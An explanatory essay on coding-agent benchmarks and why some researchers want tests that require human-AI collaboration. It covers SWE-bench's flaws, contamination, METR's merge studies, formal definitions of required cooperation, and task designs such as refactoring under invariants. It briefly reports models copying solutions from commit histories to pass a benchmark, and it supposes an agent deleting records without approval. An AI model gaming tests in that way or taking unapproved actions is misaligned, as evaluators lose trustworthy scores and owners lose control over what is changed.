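# Coding benchmarks that require human-AI collaboration

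## How coding agents are usually tested, and why some researchers want to test the team

AI developers compare their models using coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most current benchmarks test coding agents, language models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps to complete a programming task. They usually use single-agent evaluation, in which the agent gets the whole task at the start, no person takes part, and a program checks the submitted code. A smaller group of benchmarks sets collaboration-required tasks, which an agent rarely or never solves alone but can solve with a person. The person may, for instance, know of an unwritten requirement or make a judgement that the agent cannot. Researchers developed these benchmarks because they were dissatisfied with single-agent evaluation.

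### From issue to hidden tests

The best-known single-agent benchmark for code is *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built its 2,294 tasks from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects. On GitHub, which hosts these projects, users report bugs or request features by opening "issues", and contributors propose code changes in "pull requests", which the project's maintainers may merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing.

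One of the tasks comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user called the function `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the program crashed because it used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The issue contains a few lines of code that reproduce the crash and little else. The agent receives the issue and a copy of the codebase from before the fix. It has to find the function, work out why `kern` has no value, and write a patch, a file that lists the lines to change.

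The benchmark's software then applies the patch and runs two sets of hidden tests, which the agent doesn't see. The "fail-to-pass" set includes a test from the original repair that calls `kernS` on the same text and requires the result to equal 2x/(x−1). This test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the repair, and they catch patches that break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

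Most tasks involve a lot of searching. Jimenez and colleagues report that the average issue has 195 words and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, of which the human repair changes about 33. The best model they tried in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

That percentage is an estimate of pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If every attempt at a task has the same probability p of success, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown, and Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that putting the observed success rate into this formula gives answers that are too low on average. Their remedy is to run n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c attempts that pass, and compute the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least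 one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a worked example in which 50 of 200 attempts pass, so pass@1 is 0.25. For pass@10, the simple formula gives 0.944 and the corrected one gives 0.948. The difference grows when the total number of attempts is smaller.

The distinction matters for any claim that an agent needs a person. An agent with a one in four chance of solving a task on each try will nearly always solve it within ten tries, so a single failure is weak evidence that it needed help. But if the agent lacks a fact it can't infer, extra tries help very little.

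### What the format takes for granted

The SymPy task suits single-agent evaluation well because the issue contains everything a solver would otherwise have to ask the person who reported it, and a patch that passes the tests is very probably a good one. Many of the original SWE-bench tasks are much less suited to this format.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had opened an issue saying that one function ignores its `copy` option and asking whether they were missing something. An agent must first guess whether this is a bug. To pass the hidden test, its code must also issue a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed in a later version, and the wording must match exactly, including the version numbers. The issue does not mention a warning, and the wording came from a pull request discussion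 that the agent cannot see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for an agent, although a human contributor could have asked the maintainers what they wanted.

To find out how common such cases were, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly its description was underspecified, meaning that it left out something needed for a correct solution, and on how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings and discarded any task rated 2 or above. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. Including other faults, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. These figures are on the high side because one reviewer's rating was enough to remove a task, and OpenAI thought the filter was probably overzealous. In August 2024, it released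 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, up from 16% on the original.

This filtering made sense for measuring what an agent can do alone, but it also removed the tasks on which an agent would have needed to ask someone for missing information. The SWE-bench site describes the 500 remaining tasks as solvable given the available information, so an agent gains nothing on them from being good at noticing gaps and asking about them.

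The discarded tasks would not necessarily make a good test of collaboration, because some of them were badly graded. If a test requires arbitrary wording, a person who supplies that wording is giving away the answer, and the team's success would tell an evaluator very little about either partner. A missing requirement makes for a fair collaborative task only if a real colleague would know and care about it.

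### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in model announcements, and by early 2026 it had nearly stopped moving. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February. To see whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark. (The audit covered only tasks that the model found hard, so the rate does not carry over to the rest.)

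In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description never mentions. In one SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three issues, but the agent receives the text of only one.

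The second problem was contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the tasks and their solutions. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. It got the missing requirement from its training data, whereas a developer would have learned it from a colleague, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

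OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks drawn from project histories in much the same way. Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. By then, scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

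OpenAI suggested a cause that isn't specific to either benchmark. People write issues and pull requests to work with one another, often through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the merged code and the tests may not fit together as a clean, isolated task. OpenAI therefore called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for models, though the same problem could also be a reason to include those exchanges in the test.

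FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, is a successor along those lines. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Its grading is stricter, combining hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist of what makes a change fit to merge. But the agent still works autonomously on a single issue, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

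### Code that passes and code that people can use

The case for grading coding agents more strictly draws heavily on work by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, published in August 2025, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average to resolve each issue. The agent could not see the tests that the human developers had written, and 38% of its attempts passed them, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way.

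METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of them as they stood. Four had passed all the tests, but even these included too few tests of their own. Three of the four also had documentation below the project's standard, and three had formatting or typing faults. The researchers estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole job. That estimate is rough, since it comes from four cases and the researchers did not maintain the projects. Both projects also have unusually high standards.

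A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), addressed some of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which gives an idea of how much such verdicts vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may well be different for current agents.

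Neither study shows that the agents lacked knowledge only a person could supply. METR's researchers read all 18 issues in the first study and believed none required private information; the agent fell short of standards it could have found in the repository. The agents also had only one attempt, which matters more for collaboration. A human contributor submits a change, gets feedback and tries again, which is why METR declined to call the result a fundamental limit on what agents can do. A reviewer's comment that the documentation was missing might have fixed much of the trouble. Single-agent evaluation gives no one a chance to make that comment, so it can't measure how well the agent would respond.

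### The case for centaur evaluations

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that machine-learning researchers should run more "centaur evaluations", in which a human and an AI system solve a task together and receive one score. Their project page at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists what a test designer must decide in advance: who the human is and what training they may have, what each partner can see and do, and how to score the outcome, including the budget of time and computation.

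These researchers borrow from economics to define what they call a centaur production function, Y = f(K, L). Y is the team's performance, K is the amount of computation (measured in tokens, the units of text that a model processes), and L is the minutes of human time. Each model has its own f. Setting K to zero gives the human-alone baseline f(0, L), and setting L to zero gives the AI-alone baseline f(K, 0). Comparing the team's result with each baseline shows how much the person gains from the AI and how much the AI gains from the person. The function also describes how much an extra minute of human time adds at given values of K and L. A SWE-bench score measures only the case where L is zero, so two models with the same score could differ a great deal when a person has ten minutes to help.

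Researchers who want to test the team argue that models soon score near the top of exam-style benchmarks, which then stop separating good models from better ones. They also argue that qualities such as helpfulness, or explanations that a user can act on, are hard to observe unless somebody has to use them. Haupt argues that if researchers reward models for doing human tasks on their own, models will get better at that and not at working with people.

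*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case and adds that most benchmarks reward confident, definitive answers, which leaves little reason to train a model to ask clarifying questions. It cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that making an AI system more accurate when it works alone can make the human-AI team perform worse, because people find the more complex system harder to predict. This finding directly supports the measurement argument, because it means that ranking models by how they perform alone can mislead people choosing one to work with. The claim about incentives is plausible but harder to check, because it rests on economic reasoning about how benchmarks influence research, which commercial demand also influences.

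The most obvious objection to testing with people is that it is expensive. A static benchmark needs only computing time, whereas a study with people needs recruitment, ethical approval and wages, and the model may be out of date by the time the results are published. The Stanford page acknowledges the expense and suggests limiting it through crowd workers, comparisons inside deployed products, and competitions. Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo benchmarks for basic screening, use simulated partners while a design is still changing, and save real participants for systems close to deployment. They admit that simulated people probably understate fatigue, bias and the variety of real users, and so cannot replace real participants at that last stage.

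People also vary in programming skill and in how well they work with AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose handling this with the standard tools of human-subjects research, such as adequate samples and designs in which each participant works under several conditions (the set-ups being compared, for example a human alone or a human-AI team). Such designs are harder to use in programming because someone who has solved a task cannot come to it fresh a second time. Each person therefore needs different tasks in different conditions, and the experimenter has to balance their difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues regard measuring people's skill at working with AI as a good place to start.

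The replies do least to answer the objection that human studies are hard to repeat. A lab can rerun a solo benchmark on a newer model and compare the scores directly. To repeat a human study, it would need new participants, whose habits with AI tools may have changed since the first one. Standard protocols and published interaction logs reduce the problem, but rankings of human-AI teams will always be noisier than rankings of agents alone.

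Researchers can grade a team's code with the same hidden tests they use for an agent's, so the worry that "good collaboration" is a matter of taste is less of a concern in software than in other fields. Kulveit and colleagues propose starting with software for this reason. Their minimal experiment would use real GitHub issues and assign participants to one of four conditions: human alone, AI alone, human and AI working at the same time, and human and AI taking turns.

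The choice of issues then matters a great deal. The Stanford page distinguishes existing benchmarks opened to human-AI teams from tasks built for teams from the start. Opening SWE-bench Verified to teams would take little work, but its reviewers had already removed issues with missing details that a person might supply, and an agent that solves four in five tasks on its own leaves little room for a partner to improve the score. To isolate the human contribution, evaluators need tasks designed so that a person has something to contribute. *CentaurEval* (2025) builds such tasks for human programmers, while other benchmarks replace the person with a simulated user, which is a language model or script that holds the missing information.

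| | Single-agent test | Collaboration-required test |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the information | The agent, which gets the full task at the start | The agent holds part; a person or simulated user holds the rest or supplies a judgement |
| Object of the score | The agent's final code | The code that the team produces, sometimes with the time or human effort it took |
| Conditions | AI alone | AI alone, human alone and team; in some designs also the AI alone with everything the person would have told it |
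| Meaning of a high score | The agent can finish well-described tasks by itself | The team can finish the tasks; only a low AI-alone score shows that the agent needed the person |

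## What it means for a task to require collaboration

A low score for the agent alone does not show that a task needs a team, because the task may be impossible for everyone, or a person may be able to finish it without the agent. In 2014, researchers in automated planning strictly defined when a task needs a team, with robots and delivery trucks in mind. Later definitions are looser, and benchmark designers now describe quite different kinds of task as needing collaboration.

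### When no single agent can reach the goal

In automated planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that turns a starting situation into a desired one. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, asked when such a problem needs more than one agent. Their planning problem has four parts: the variables V that describe the world, the agents Φ with the actions each can take, the initial state I and the goal G. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects. A problem is "k-agent solvable" if some group of k agents can reach the goal using only their own actions. It has *required cooperation* if the agents can solve it together but none of them can solve it alone:

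$$\langle V,\Phi,I,G\rangle \text{ is solvable, but } \langle V,\{\phi\},I,G\rangle \text{ is unsolvable for every } \phi\in\Phi$$

Suppose a parcel has to be flown to another city and delivered to a street address there. The delivery needs both a plane and a truck, because the plane can only take the parcel as far as the airport.

Here the agents need each other because they differ. One agent may have actions that the others lack, as the plane does. Agents may also carry different equipment, such as a camera on one planetary rover and instruments for analysing rock on another. Or they may have the same kind of variable, such as location, but with different possible values, like trucks that can each drive only within their own city.

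Identical agents can need each other too. If two parcels at A must go to B and C, and both roads out of A are one-way, a single truck can deliver only one parcel. Zhang and Kambhampati also describe two thieves who want to move a diamond from one room to the next. Taking the diamond locks the door, and the switch that unlocks it is in the other room. A lone thief would get stuck with the diamond, but two can succeed if one waits by the switch. Zhang and Kambhampati call this a causal loop, since the thief needs the door unlocked to finish the job, but taking the diamond locks it.

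Zhang and Kambhampati prove that if a solvable problem has no differences between agents, no dead ends like the one-way roads, and no causal loops, any one of the agents can solve it alone. But a problem can have these features and still not require cooperation. For example, a truck and a plane differ, but the truck can deliver a parcel across town without help.

Deciding whether a given problem has required cooperation is much harder than checking for these features. Zhang and Kambhampati show that it is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. Their proof starts from the question of whether a single agent can reach a goal, which was already known to be PSPACE-complete. They then add a helper whose only action achieves the goal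 immediately, but only after the first agent has done one easy thing. The pair can always succeed and the helper can never succeed alone, so cooperation is necessary exactly when the first agent cannot solve the original problem. A fast test for required cooperation would therefore also be a fast test for whether any single-agent planning problem has a solution. Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2016) published a later version under the same title, with a planner that used the theory to reduce the number of agents it had to consider.

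To show that a task needs two partners, benchmark designers have to show that every possible solo attempt fails, but in practice they can only try some of them.

The 2014 definition, applied literally to programming, would exclude almost every task. A patch is text, and a language model can in principle produce any text, so a solo solution always exists, even if the agent has no way of knowing which patch is correct. Classical planning leaves out this uncertainty because it assumes that the planner knows the goal and the state of the world. Designers of coding benchmarks have to replace "no solo solution exists" with "a solo attempt rarely succeeds".

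In their planning work, Zhang and Kambhampati define a "super agent" that combines the actions, equipment and range of all the others. If agents need each other only because they differ, a super agent can do the job alone. For example, a truck that could fly would deliver the parcel without help. A super agent still could not steal the diamond alone, because the theft takes someone in each room. Evaluators of coding agents can run a partial version of this test by giving the agent everything the person knows and checking whether it still needs the person.

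### Cooperation that a kitchen forces

Required cooperation is a property of a task, and it leaves open how much the members of a real team rely on each other. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, propose a measure of this, which they call constructive interdependence. They describe each action a by its preconditions, pre(a), and by the facts it makes true, add(a). Two actions by different partners are interdependent if the earlier one supplies something that the later one needs:

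$$\text{add}(a_j^{t_0}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t_0+k}), \quad i \neq j$$

In each pair of actions, agent j (the giver) acts at time t₀, agent i (the receiver) acts k steps later, and an object passes from j to i. The interdependence is constructive if the object ends up as part of the goal, the giver never gets it back in the same state, and the receiver has not already had it in that state. For example, a hand-over meets these conditions if one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up and drops it into a soup that they serve, but not if they pass the same onion back and forth.

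Biswas and colleagues used two kitchens in *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and serve soup against the clock. In the "forced coordination" kitchen, a counter divides the room and neither player can reach everything needed to make and serve a soup, so they have to pass things across. In the "counter circuit" kitchen, either player can do the whole job alone, although passing onions over the central counter saves walking. The researchers recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 to play with agents trained by four different methods. All four methods aim to produce agents that cooperate well with partners they have never met.

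| Training method | Optional cooperation: reward | Optional cooperation: constructive hand-overs | Forced cooperation: reward | Forced cooperation: constructive hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the teams averaged fewer than two constructive hand-overs, even with the COLE agent, which earned the highest reward in the study. People started more than half of the hand-overs there, but the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of the ones people started. In the kitchen that forced cooperation, the agents failed to take up 37% to 41%.

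Reward correlated strongly with constructive hand-overs in the forced kitchen (0.81) but only weakly in the optional one (0.19). The high correlation is partly a result of the forced kitchen's design, because a team that has to pass ingredients for every soup will make more hand-overs if it serves more soups. The low correlation is more informative because it means a team can score well while one partner does nearly all the work. In another trial, the researchers paired the COLE and HSP agents with copies of themselves in the optional kitchen. Both pairs earned a reward of 120, but the COLE pair made 10.2 constructive hand-overs and the HSP pair made 1.8.

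This is the main argument for building coding tasks that an agent can't finish alone, because a good team score reveals little about the collaboration if the agent could have done the task by itself. The measure would be hard to apply to programming. It tracks objects through a fully visible game, but a programmer's most useful contribution may be a remark that changes the agent's plan, which leaves no object to track. The game-playing agents were also not language models, so their tendency to ignore partners may not carry over to coding agents.

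### CentaurEval's two inequalities

*CentaurEval*, the benchmark for human programmers and coding agents, defines necessary collaboration with probabilities and average scores. For a task t, an agent 𝒜 and a human ℋ, it sets two conditions:

$$\Pr(\text{Solve}(t,\mathcal{A})) \le \theta_{\text{low}}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Score}(s_{\mathcal{H}+\mathcal{A}})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{Score}(s_{\mathcal{H}})] \ge \delta$$

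The first inequality caps the agent's chance of solving the task alone at a small threshold, θ_low. The second requires the team's expected score to exceed the human's by at least a positive margin, δ. In principle the first inequality applies to every autonomous agent, but the benchmark's designers could only check it on particular models, with cut-offs of 5% and 10%.

Neither inequality requires the human to fail alone. A programmer who solves a task 60% of the time unaided and 80% of the time with an agent satisfies the second one for any δ up to 0.2. Under the 2014 definition, a task does not qualify if any single programmer can solve it. The *CentaurEval* abstract describes the tasks as intractable for people or models alone, but the design section requires only that unaided human work be "suboptimal", and participants working without AI passed 18.89% of their tasks. The formal definition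 matches the design section, since it covers tasks on which the agent needs human help and the person does better with the agent.

That benefit may come mostly from saving time. The designers deliberately added repetitive code and unfamiliar programming interfaces, and gave participants an hour per task. Someone who could finish alone in three hours would fail without help but pass with an agent that writes code faster. The agent's speed is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the person couldn't solve the problem alone.

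*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses two terms that help to separate these cases. Human *augmentation* means that the team does better than the human alone, and human-AI *synergy* means that it does better than either the human or the AI alone. The paper illustrates the difference with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%, which is synergy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%, which is augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone was more accurate than the team.

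CentaurEval's second inequality requires augmentation. Whether synergy follows depends on the constants δ and θ_low. If the score is pass or fail, its expected value is the probability of passing, which can't be negative. The team must then pass with probability at least δ, while the agent alone passes with probability at most θ_low, so the team is sure to beat the agent whenever δ is larger than θ_low.

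This makes synergy much easier to reach on collaboration-required tasks than elsewhere, because the designers have pushed the agent's solo score close to zero and a team that beats the human will nearly always beat both. Across experiments in general, Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation on average but no synergy. That result is consistent with easier synergy on collaboration-required tasks, because their analysis required a measured score for each partner alone and, as they point out, left out tasks that one partner cannot do alone. In an updated analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons of human-AI teams with people alone, but only 171 included the AI-alone result needed to check for synergy.

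A team can also achieve synergy on a task that either partner could have managed alone, as the bird pictures show. Coding tasks can likewise benefit from a partner without requiring one. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted existing tasks so that a human partner would be useful, and used a simulated user as that partner. GPT-4.1 passed 52.2% of the coding tasks with the partner and 39.1% without one, so the partner helped, but a good share of the tasks did not require it.

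### Information, authority and ability

An agent may need a person who knows something it doesn't, has the right to decide something, or can do something the agent can't. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same division in a system that lets an AI agent call on people for help. The system's profile of each person lists their information, authority and capabilities. They tested it on travel planning and story writing, so their results provide little evidence about programming, but the division fits programming well. Within their six patterns of human involvement, Wu and colleagues similarly separate facts and preferences that the agent lacks from sensitive actions that only a human may approve.

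An agent changing how a company's software rounds invoices may need a person's help because it lacks information, authority or ability. It lacks information if the finance department has a rule that nobody wrote down. It lacks authority if the change involves deleting old records, which only a manager may approve. It lacks ability if the existing code is so tangled that the agent can't work out where the rounding happens, although an experienced programmer could.

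A better model can make a person's skill unnecessary, but it still has no access to an unwritten rule or a manager's approval unless someone provides it. Tasks that depend on a person's information or authority should therefore require collaboration for several generations of models, while those that depend on a person's skill may stop requiring it with the next. The tasks in *CentaurEval* depend mainly on skill. Participants worked from the same kind of written brief and starter code as the agents and held no private facts, so they contributed skill in interpreting unclear requirements, diagrams and old code. *CentaurEval* describes the need for collaboration as "model-relative rather than a fixed task property". It tested models available in July 2025, and newer agents may already solve many of the tasks alone.

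Missing information is a lasting reason for collaboration only if the agent can't get it some other way. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing error messages and code samples, and gave agents only the short versions. Claude Sonnet 4 made up for some of the missing detail by exploring the code at length and trying several fixes. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled the gaps from what it already knew about the projects. If running the program reproduces an error message, an agent can recover it without asking the person, and stronger agents will recover more of this kind of detail. A task that relies on missing information to require collaboration therefore needs a fact that is absent from the code, the documentation and the training data.

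Authority has a different weakness, which is that hidden tests examine only the finished code, so an agent that deletes the old records without asking can still pass. An evaluator who cares about permission has to look at the agent's actions as well. Wu and colleagues do this in tasks with sensitive operations, where they count a run as safe only if the agent carried out no protected action without approval. A company can also remove the need for a manager, without any improvement in the model, by letting its agent delete records.

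Access is a borderline case. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, gives the agent and the customer separate sets of tools, so in some phone problems only the customer can switch off airplane mode. The agent may understand the problem perfectly and still need the customer to change the setting. This need resembles the need for authority because a more capable model doesn't remove it. It lasts until somebody connects the agent to the device.

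### How guessing weakens the guarantee

Private information also helps benchmark designers by putting a mathematical limit on how often an agent can succeed alone. Suppose a task has five private yes/no requirements, such as whether to keep blank entries or whether to count weekends. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, the answers are independent, and a program passes only if it gets all five right. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. An agent that doesn't ask has to guess, so however well it programs, it passes at most 1 time in 32 on average, or about 3.1%.

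The limit is much weaker if the agent may try repeatedly. Ten different guesses cover ten of the 32 combinations, so at least one of them passes 31% of the time. Ten independent random guesses, some of which may repeat, do slightly worse:

$$1-\left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{10} \approx 27\%$$

With n such requirements, the probability that one of k different guesses succeeds is k/2ⁿ, up to a maximum of 1. A designer who wants to keep pass@10 below 5% therefore needs at least eight yes/no requirements, which give 10/256, or 3.9%, whereas seven would give 7.8%.

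Other kinds of test have the same problem. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves multiple-choice questions out of its pass@k results because repeated guessing inflates them. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates a task as open to guessing if uninformed guesses pass at least 10% of the time. By that standard, the five-requirement task is acceptable with one attempt but clearly not with ten.

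Real requirements are also rarely as unpredictable as coin flips. If a programmer who knew the usual conventions could guess each of the five answers correctly 80% of the time, the most likely combination would pass on the first try 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Feedback can make collaboration even less necessary. If the grader reports which of the five requirements a program has violated, the agent can reverse its wrong answers and pass by its second attempt.

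Designers can avoid much of this by asking for things with many possible values. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five pieces of information from each programming and database task, and rejected any piece that an agent could find by searching or guessing. One piece they removed was the exact value that a program should return when it fails to read its input. They then kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking questions.

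The limit also fails if the answers have entered the model's training data, as with the `edit_only` parameter in SWE-bench Verified. *CentaurEval* varies details such as the data sizes and function names in each task, which makes a memorised solution less useful. But the difficulty of its tasks doesn't rest on private answers, so no calculation like the one above can limit how often an agent will solve them. The designers have to measure that rate, and they report both pass@1 and pass@10 for agents working alone.

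### What each condition rules out

To find out whether a task really needs both partners, and why, an evaluator can run it under four conditions.

A low score when the AI works alone is evidence that the agent would not have succeeded without a human. That evidence is stronger when the agents are more capable and get more attempts, but it leaves open whether anyone can do the task at all. If some human-AI teams pass, the task is possible and the hidden tests accept at least one solution that a team can find.

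The human-alone condition rules out teams in which the person does all the work. For a fair comparison, people in both conditions need similar skills and the same amount of time. If they do just as well without the agent, the agent added nothing to the result.

In the full-information condition, the agent again works alone, but the evaluator tells it at the start everything the person would have told it. This is the coding version of the super agent. If the agent now passes, it had the programming ability and lacked only information. If it still fails, it may lack an ability, the tests may be faulty, or the person's contribution may be something nobody can write down in advance, such as a reaction to a first draft.

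The combinations are more useful than any single score:

| AI alone | Human alone | Team | AI with full information | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | High | The agent needed the person's information, and the person needed the agent's help with the code |
| Low | Low | High | Low | The agent needed the person's ability, or guidance during the work |
| Low | High | High | High or low | The agent needed the person, but the person did not need the agent |
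| Low | Low | Low | High | The task is possible, but the information did not get from the person to the agent |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | The task is too hard for everyone tested, or the tests are faulty |
| High | High or low | High | High | The agent did not need the person |

Trinh and colleagues built their benchmark around the full-information comparison. They required low scores from agents that could not ask questions, and a pass rate close to 90% from at least one model that had all the missing information. The second requirement screens out tasks that are too hard. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of the programming tasks within three attempts when it received the missing information at the start, but only 9.4% when it had to ask a simulated person for it. Difficult code and faulty tests cannot explain most of that gap, which arose because the agent did not ask for what it needed. The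 benchmark can show that an agent needs a person's knowledge, but it has no human-alone condition to test whether the person needs the agent.

*CentaurEval* has the opposite gap. Its four conditions are people alone, AI alone, AI with a researcher who steps in only to fix procedural failures, and people working with AI. It has no full-information condition, and adding one would be difficult because participants had no private facts to give the agent. The designers would have to write down an expert's reading of each task, or a plan for solving it, and give the agent that instead. Without that condition, the results can show that people contributed something the agent lacked, but not whether clearer instructions would have worked as well.

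## Two kinds of task: refactoring under invariants and failure localisation

Refactoring and failure localisation are ordinary programming tasks in which a person could contribute facts that only they know, and an evaluator could check whether the code reflects those facts. Refactoring is restructuring code without changing what it does, and the person may know which properties of the old program must be preserved. Failure localisation is finding the part of a program that causes an observed failure, before anyone repairs it, and the person may be the only one who can see the failure happen.

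### Why tests miss some invariants

Programmers refactor to make code easier to read and change, for example by merging two near-identical functions. An invariant is a property that must still hold after the refactoring. A project's tests check only the invariants that somebody thought of, and only on the inputs they chose.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how much such tests miss. They had six models simplify or speed up small Python programs from three standard datasets, then compared the outputs of each program's old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs, a technique called differential fuzzing. Of the 3,538 rewritten programs analysed, 933 behaved differently from the original on at least one input, and 202 of those (22%) passed every existing test. The tests missed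 about the same share in the dataset with 21 tests per problem as in the one with three. The models included GPT-4o and several older open ones, so current models probably break fewer programs, but the tests still have the same gaps.

*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that fuzzing can prove two programs differ, but a finite run without discrepancies doesn't prove they are equivalent. Fuzzing also compares only the outputs that the tester records, which usually leave out log entries, calls to another company's server and speed. In *FrontierRefactor* (2026), which tests whether refactoring makes code faster, 19.3% of submissions ran slower than the original. Across its 60 tasks, passing the functional tests had almost no correlation with a speed-up (0.04).

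An extra test could catch any of these problems, but only if someone knows that the property matters. A log entry stops being an internal detail when another team writes a script that reads it, and that script may be in a repository the agent can't see.

### A constructed example: merging two payment functions

In this invented example, an online shop's payment module has two nearly identical functions, one for web orders and one for phone orders, and the task is to merge them. The agent gets the code and its visible tests, all of which pass. The person has maintained the module for years and knows three invariants that nobody wrote down.

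One invariant is that the module rounds the tax on each item before adding up the results. For three items at £1.02 each with 20% tax, the tax on each is 20.4p, which rounds to 20p, so the total tax is 60p. An agent that adds the prices first gets 20% of £3.06, which rounds to 61p. The visible tests use orders with a single item, where both methods give the same result.

Retries also must not charge the customer twice. If the connection drops after the card company has taken the money, the module resends the request with the same identifier, so the card company recognises the repeat and doesn't charge again. If the agent moves the line that creates the identifier into the retry loop, every retry gets a new identifier and the customer may pay twice. The visible tests would not reveal this because their fake card company always answers the first time.

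The last invariant concerns a log field called `batch_ref`. Nothing in the shop's code reads it, but the finance team's script does. An agent tidying up unused data could reasonably delete it.

The evaluator writes one hidden test for each invariant. The tax on the three-item order must be 60p, a simulated dropped connection must lead to exactly one charge, and the log must contain the right `batch_ref`. A fourth check confirms that the restructuring happened: both kinds of order must use the same function, and the old copies must be gone. Without it, an agent could return the original code and pass every invariant test. If each check scores 1 or 0, the overall result is their product:

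$$\text{pass} = S \times I_{\text{rounding}} \times I_{\text{retries}} \times I_{\text{log}}$$

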